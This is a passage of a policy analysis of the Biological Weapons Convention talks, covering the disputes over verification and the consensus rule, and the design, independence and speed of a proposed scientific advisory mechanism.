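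The American and Russian positions on verification have not moved much closer. In a paper for the December 2023 session, the United States argued that periodic inspections of biological facilities would not provide the information needed to verify compliance. Russia still wants a binding protocol, and the United States still had doubts about binding language in August 2026.

That August session also suggests that the disagreement extended beyond one or two governments. NTI found members deeply divided over transfers, with some wanting easier access to materials and technology and others defending their right to restrict exports. Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a compromise on the annual forms. In February, Guthrie had concluded that only a few delegations were delaying progress, after finding that the vast majority of delegates he had spoken with supported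 the overall package. This is useful testimony, but delegates can support a package in conversation while their governments still dispute parts of it.

### Consensus as a veto

Those who blame the consensus rule point out that a different government has blocked agreement each decade: the United States in 2001, Iran in 2016 and Russia in 2024. Think Global Health argues that the rule encourages governments to pursue unrelated political disputes in treaty negotiations and limits agreements to what the least willing state will accept.

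The main precedent is the Ad Hoc Group, which halted in 2001 because it needed consensus to proceed. In December 2025 a few delegations were pressing for decisions in any future activities to be made by consensus, and Guthrie wondered in CBW Events whether they knew what their own predecessors had said about the rule when the Ad Hoc Group halted. The position of China, Iran and Russia contains a tension. They condemn the United States for stopping the protocol, but their vision of a stronger treaty, as Littlewood and Lentzos describe it, depends on procedures that every state has agreed to.

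Meyer has tried to limit the consensus rule's effects without abandoning it. From the second day of the December 2025 session, at Canada's suggestion, he refused any amendment that only one delegation supported. "Consensus here is not a veto," he told delegates, according to CBW Events' *‘Slow, slow, park, park, slow’* (2025). The practice affected Germany as well as Russia and Iran. Germany lost an amendment for lack of support and could not reopen the paragraph when it found supporters the next day. The practice did not stop delegations from using up time. Russia spoke more often than any other delegation that week, and Guthrie could not tell whether it wanted to improve the text or to delay until the session ended. Under the consensus rule, a single delegation can also still block the finished report.

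Several delegations defended consensus in February 2026 as the foundation of multilateral work. The best argument for it is that a treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a verification protocol adopted over American or Russian objections would not open those countries' laboratories to inspection. Negotiators could have produced a text without the United States in 2001, but it would not have bound the United States.

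This argument is much weaker for the two mechanisms, because a science body can give advice and a voluntary fund can pay for projects without every government's approval. Funding could still be a problem, because the 2024 proposals relied on compulsory contributions from all members for extra staff and meetings, and a state that had lost a vote might refuse to pay its share.

### Voting

The rules of procedure for BWC meetings allow votes, but members have never held one. CBW Events reported in December 2024 that most members are reluctant to start voting because they might be in the minority on a later question.

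Russia has particular reason to worry about losing votes. The General Assembly's disarmament committee has rejected its proposals on UN investigations of biological weapons use three times, with 63 states voting against the first in 2020. Western governments could also lose votes, because developing countries make up much of the membership and many of them want fewer restrictions on transfers.

The Working Group cannot adopt its own report by vote, because paragraph 16, as reproduced in BWC Working Group documents, requires consensus. Members would have to vote at a Special Conference or at the Review Conference in 2027 instead. A majority can call a Special Conference, as Britain confirmed, but if delegations then insisted on consensus, Russia or Iran could object there too.

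### Letting states opt in

Littlewood and Lentzos suggest a different model, in which states join only the arrangements they support. They contrast it with three visions of a stronger treaty that they found among the members in 2024.

China, Iran and Russia favour the traditional approach of a single binding agreement, but their priorities differ. Iran is most concerned with sanctions and technology transfer. China wants to begin by reviewing the 1990s protocol. Russia has revived proposals for lists of pathogens and equipment, and for judging compliance by quantities.

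A more varied group of states, many from different regional blocs, takes a pragmatic approach. Many would like binding measures but are willing to discuss what would work before choosing a legal form. Britain, the United States and the European Union mostly prefer to build incrementally on existing arrangements. They oppose treating a single binding instrument as the only way forward, but they do not oppose every binding measure. In 2023, for instance, the United States proposed that the Working Group consider making the annual forms a legal requirement.

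An opt-in system would suit the pragmatic and incremental groups, which already accept that states can move at different speeds. The traditional group would be hard to persuade. In 2023 Russia submitted a paper on behalf of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, its military alliance with several former Soviet states, that opposed voluntary visits to laboratories as an alternative to verification. The paper also called it unacceptable for international mechanisms to duplicate the BWC's functions. If members needed consensus to create an opt-in system under the treaty, they would probably meet the same objections.

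Willing states can cooperate outside the treaty without needing consensus among all its members. Think Global Health recommended such "minilateral" cooperation in 2022, starting with a common international standard for managing laboratory safety and security. Existing networks could help poorer laboratories adopt the standard, and regulators from 11 countries could check one another's compliance. Think Global Health presented this as a supplement to the BWC. It would do little to reassure states about a government that chose not to take part.

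### Moving to the Geneva Protocol

Guthrie suggested in CBW Events in August 2026 that members of the 1925 Geneva Protocol could use it as another forum, taking up investigations of alleged use and the scientific advice needed to support them. But the Protocol bans only use, so it is a poor place to deal with suspicions about secret programmes.

The Protocol's members would also bring familiar disputes. Russia wants to revise the UN Secretary-General's procedures for investigating alleged use, while states including Norway, Chile and South Africa have resisted. Iran wants countries to withdraw their reservations to the Protocol, some of which preserve a right to retaliate in kind. Russia, Iran and the United States all belong to the Protocol, so changing the forum would not by itself remove any of them from the negotiation. In December 2024, Guthrie asked whether moving the work elsewhere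 might weaken the BWC further, and whether voting would then be the lesser evil.

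## The criticism that science advice has come too slowly

The convention's members came close to creating a scientific advisory body in December 2022, and can now do so in 2027 at the earliest. Part of the delay dates from December 2024, when Russia halted the talks. But delegations have also argued for years over how the body should work, and critics complain that biology has advanced in the meantime.

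### What the body would do

Article XII of the BWC requires members to take new scientific and technological developments into account when they review how the treaty is working, but they have no regular source of advice on these developments. The International Science Council (2025), a global federation of scientific organisations, notes that members have relied on ad hoc panels and occasional papers from national delegations. Its experts want a dedicated mechanism that would give timely advice to every member, including countries with few scientists of their own.

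The basic design for science advice dates from papers that delegates circulated in July and August 2024. Littlewood and Lentzos describe an advisory group open to all members, a subcommittee of up to 30 people, and temporary groups for subjects that need specialist knowledge. The scientists would look for both dangers and developments that could help the treaty. In December 2024, Littlewood and Lentzos thought the plans were advanced enough for the Working Group to recommend them early in 2025.

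The October 2025 draft from the BWC Working Group sets out a yearly cycle:

1. The Review Conference chooses broad themes by consensus, and the annual Meeting of States Parties may assign narrower topics within them.
2. A Review Group, to which each member may nominate one expert, meets for four days and writes a general review.
3. A Reporting Committee of 25 experts holds two three-day meetings and adds findings and recommendations.
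4. The chair presents both documents to the next annual meeting.

A temporary working group of up to 15 people could study a single issue in depth and bring in outside specialists. The mechanism would have three full-time staff and could only give advice. Its mandate would end at the next Review Conference unless members renewed it.

### The chemical weapons model

According to CBW Events, Meyer drew on the chemical weapons treaty's Scientific Advisory Board when he presented his proposals in August 2025. That board has 25 members, who serve in a personal capacity for rotating terms (UNIDIR, 2026). The BWC's Reporting Committee would also have 25 members serving in a personal capacity.

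The main addition is the Review Group, which could have as many as 189 experts. UNIDIR calls the result a "hybrid model" that tries to combine broad participation with focused technical work.

The BWC's science advisory mechanism would have no permanent organisation behind it, so it would depend more on governments. Under the October 2025 draft, governments would appoint the committee, choose the themes and approve each temporary group, which would give them more opportunities to delay the work.

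### What delegations settled in August 2026

The ninth session produced agreement on several parts of the design, all of it conditional on the whole report.

| Feature | October 2025 draft | August 2026 talks |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Review Conference sets themes; annual meeting may add topics within them | Agreed: Review Conference assigns topics; states parties may approve others |
| Reports | Yearly, to the annual meeting | Agreed: yearly to states parties, with a five-year compilation for the Review Conference |
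| Committee membership | 25 experts, appointed by the Review Conference | Agreed in part; "by consensus" and wording on regional and gender balance still open |
| Temporary groups | Created if no state objects in writing | Agreed: they "may be established for a specific time" |
| Chair and vice-chairs | Appointed by the annual meeting | Mostly agreed, with two points in brackets |

The reporting schedule caused the most confusion. On 18 August several delegations realised that they had let through wording that would send the committee's annual reports to the five-yearly Review Conference. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, a machine-generated transcript, records Britain's objection that saving up five reports "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice". Panama and Singapore also wanted yearly reports. Russia replied that Article XII assigns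 the review of science to the Review Conference. Meyer remarked that they had "lost half an hour for nothing" and returned the wording to its earlier status.

A small group led by Pakistan found the compromise the next day. According to CBW Events, the Review Group would report each year to "states parties". This gives Britain the annual advice it wanted without settling what the annual meeting may do with that advice.

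Delegations had disagreed about temporary groups since at least February 2026, when they disputed who could create them and what should happen to their findings. The October 2025 draft used a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a state objects in writing by a deadline. The procedure would apply twice, first to creating a group and then to approving its members, so a single government could stop it at either stage. The alternative was to involve the annual meeting, which has been unable to agree on its own rules. The phrase that delegations accepted in August does not itself specify who would establish a group, and Meyer had already set aside the wider arguments about consensus and the annual meeting.

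Delegations also agreed that members could confer informally, perhaps online, to replace a committee member who left early. But the United States had assumed that all replacements would come from the Review Group, while Russia thought governments could propose other people. The United States accepted the paragraph but said it would have to look again at the related text, according to the United Nations transcript of 21 August.

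### How to keep the experts independent

Delegations have long agreed that the experts should act as individuals. On 18 August they argued at length over whether each expert should have to submit a conflict-of-interest statement.

Russia opposed the requirement, saying that it had no such practice at home and that someone could use groundless accusations to block the experts' work. In its view, the best guarantee was that a state party had nominated the expert and took responsibility for the choice. France replied that without a clear rule on independence, the debates could become political, when the aim was to let scientists talk to each other without repeating national positions. Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, said that such declarations were routine in science and not meant to punish anyone.

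Meyer doubted that the rule would have any force. He asked whether members should blame the expert or the government if an expert lied. The October 2025 draft addressed this by letting the chair and vice-chairs suspend or dismiss a member who broke the code of conduct. Germany told the meeting that delegations had since deleted earlier language on consequences. Britain suggested reviewing the membership of anyone who gave a false statement. India proposed making the statements voluntary, which Panama said could undermine the mechanism.

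Experience with the chemical weapons board supports having a rule on conflicts of interest. Poland said the board had a stronger version, which invites members to report each other's possible conflicts, and that it had never seen a government abuse it. But India said experience under the chemical treaty might have raised concerns about politicisation. Guthrie, who has sat on advisory committees, added in CBW Events that an expert who makes a false declaration can lose future work and funding. That is a weaker deterrent for someone whose career depends on the government that nominated them. The delegations did not settle the matter that day.

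### The warnings about speed

Guthrie almost headlined his last report on the February 2026 session "arguing over phrasing while biothreats develop". He decided that this would sound more pessimistic than the situation justified, but wrote in CBW Events that it contained an underlying truth. On a day spent mostly on the science mechanism, Russia had called the discussion just a "first reading" of the text (CBW Events, 2026), a description Meyer firmly rejected. The Working Group had by then used more than 45 of its 60 days.

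Turnover among diplomats has made the talks harder. Before the 2022 Review Conference, several people and organisations worked hard to teach diplomats how scientific advisory bodies work. Guthrie estimated that perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still attending by February 2026, and thought some of the speeches clearly showed the lack of experience. Bencini likewise told delegates in August that he saw few faces from 2022, according to the United Nations transcript. By then, legalistic drafting had replaced the early discussions about what science advice is for. Guthrie suggested in CBW Events that someone remind delegates of the ideas behind the text before December.

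Meyer argued for urgency when he opened the August session, citing recent reports that people had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He saw medical opportunities in this too, but feared a gap between what the technology can do and members' collective ability to understand how to govern it.

The Brussels Times reported that Guterres warned on 7 December that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop, and noted that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess science. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes him as saying that such weapons could cause "a catastrophe from which the world never recovers".

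Other critics care more about what the advice would cover and whether governments could use it. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published by UNIDIR, Khotcholava (2026) argues that threats now extend from AI-enabled risks to agriculture and materiel, and that new measures must cover all of them. The October 2025 draft is broad enough to allow this, since it lets the experts consider any relevant development, but the actual coverage would depend on the topics that governments approved.

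Pugwash, an international network of scientists, handed out a briefing note at the August session, which it presents in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026). The note treats the capacity to review science as one of three pillars of a stronger treaty, alongside institutions and verification. NTI wrote in September that the treaty faced a "defining test" and that new bodies would matter only if members had the resources, expertise and political support to use them.

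These warnings make a good case for regular advice, but they are weaker evidence that earlier advice would have produced a stronger treaty by now. Meyer said in February that much of the remaining disagreement came from political choices, not a lack of clarity. For example, a report on virus design would not settle who may restrict exports of laboratory equipment.

Relevant expertise already exists. At the August events that UNIDIR described, speakers presented a scale from the research organisation RAND for grading the risks of AI-enabled biological tools, such as protein-design algorithms. Researchers in Hamburg are testing an AI model that could detect when someone has replaced a bacterial strain with one that makes a harmful agent. But members lack a routine way to have such work assessed for the treaty and explained to diplomats. UNIDIR's speakers recommended short briefs and informal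 briefings for that purpose.

### Control over the experts and the link to cooperation

Governments have reasons for wanting a say in who advises them. On 21 August, Uganda's delegate said it would be shocking if experts discussed disease outbreaks affecting Uganda without representatives from the country or its neighbours. Panama argued that Latin America, Africa and Europe have different vulnerabilities. Earlier that week, Niger had asked for wording that would guarantee fair regional representation, not just encourage it. Most delegations that spoke supported this, but the United States wanted to remove the language on regional and gender balance.

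A small committee chosen only for its expertise would probably work faster. But member states that had no part in choosing it might distrust its findings, and would have no obligation to act on them. The Review Group is a reasonable answer to that problem, although it adds a stage before the committee can report.

Many developing countries also want the cooperation mechanism in return for accepting the science body. In August delegations rearranged parts of the draft so that the decisions on the two mechanisms would mirror each other, which Guthrie took as a sign of how closely governments connect them. There is also a practical argument for the link. Littlewood and Lentzos suggest that the science body could identify a promising technology and the cooperation mechanism could then pay for a pilot project.

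The disadvantage of linking science advice to the cooperation fund is that progress on one may have to wait for the other. In August, Pakistan's group brought several agreed paragraphs on science to the full meeting, but the group working on the fund did not reach consensus.

Governments can also use the science text as leverage in other disputes. On 18 August, Russia declined to approve several paragraphs on the science mechanism until other delegations accepted an unresolved paragraph in Annex I. Meyer complained that the meeting repeatedly had to wait for that paragraph. Three days later, however, Russia allowed the paragraph on review topics to go through.

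### Whether it could keep pace

Under the October 2025 timetable, members would have 60 days to nominate experts, and the Review Group would normally meet within 90 days of the Review Conference. If that conference is in late 2027, the first full report would probably arrive in late 2028, six years after members decided to develop the mechanism. The two standing bodies together would then have ten days of formal meetings a year. In August delegations also agreed that the committee could meet informally online as often as necessary.

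This would be enough for a useful yearly survey. Responding to a sudden development would be harder, because the experts might need governments to approve a new topic or a temporary group. If approval requires consensus, one government could block a subject it found awkward, as it could with the expert meetings before 2022.

The same rule could affect the reports. Under the October 2025 draft, the experts would adopt each report by consensus but include minority views. In August 2025, delegations discussed what "consensus" meant in this context but reached no firm conclusion. If every expert must accept every finding, one could hold back a warning that the rest support. A report can still come out on time if the experts need only agree that it describes their differences fairly. Speakers at the UNIDIR event favoured recording dissent openly, which they said was often more useful than a unanimous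 text.

On 18 August delegations accepted that the Review Conference would decide whether to renew the body's mandate, but put off deciding whether to include the words "by consensus". If those words stay in, a single government that disliked the experts' work could end the mandate after five years by refusing to renew it.

The October 2025 draft allows the support unit to post findings online and send them to national contacts, so the advice could reach governments even if the annual meeting is deadlocked. A government could then use the advice to update its own laws or laboratory rules without waiting for the other members to agree.
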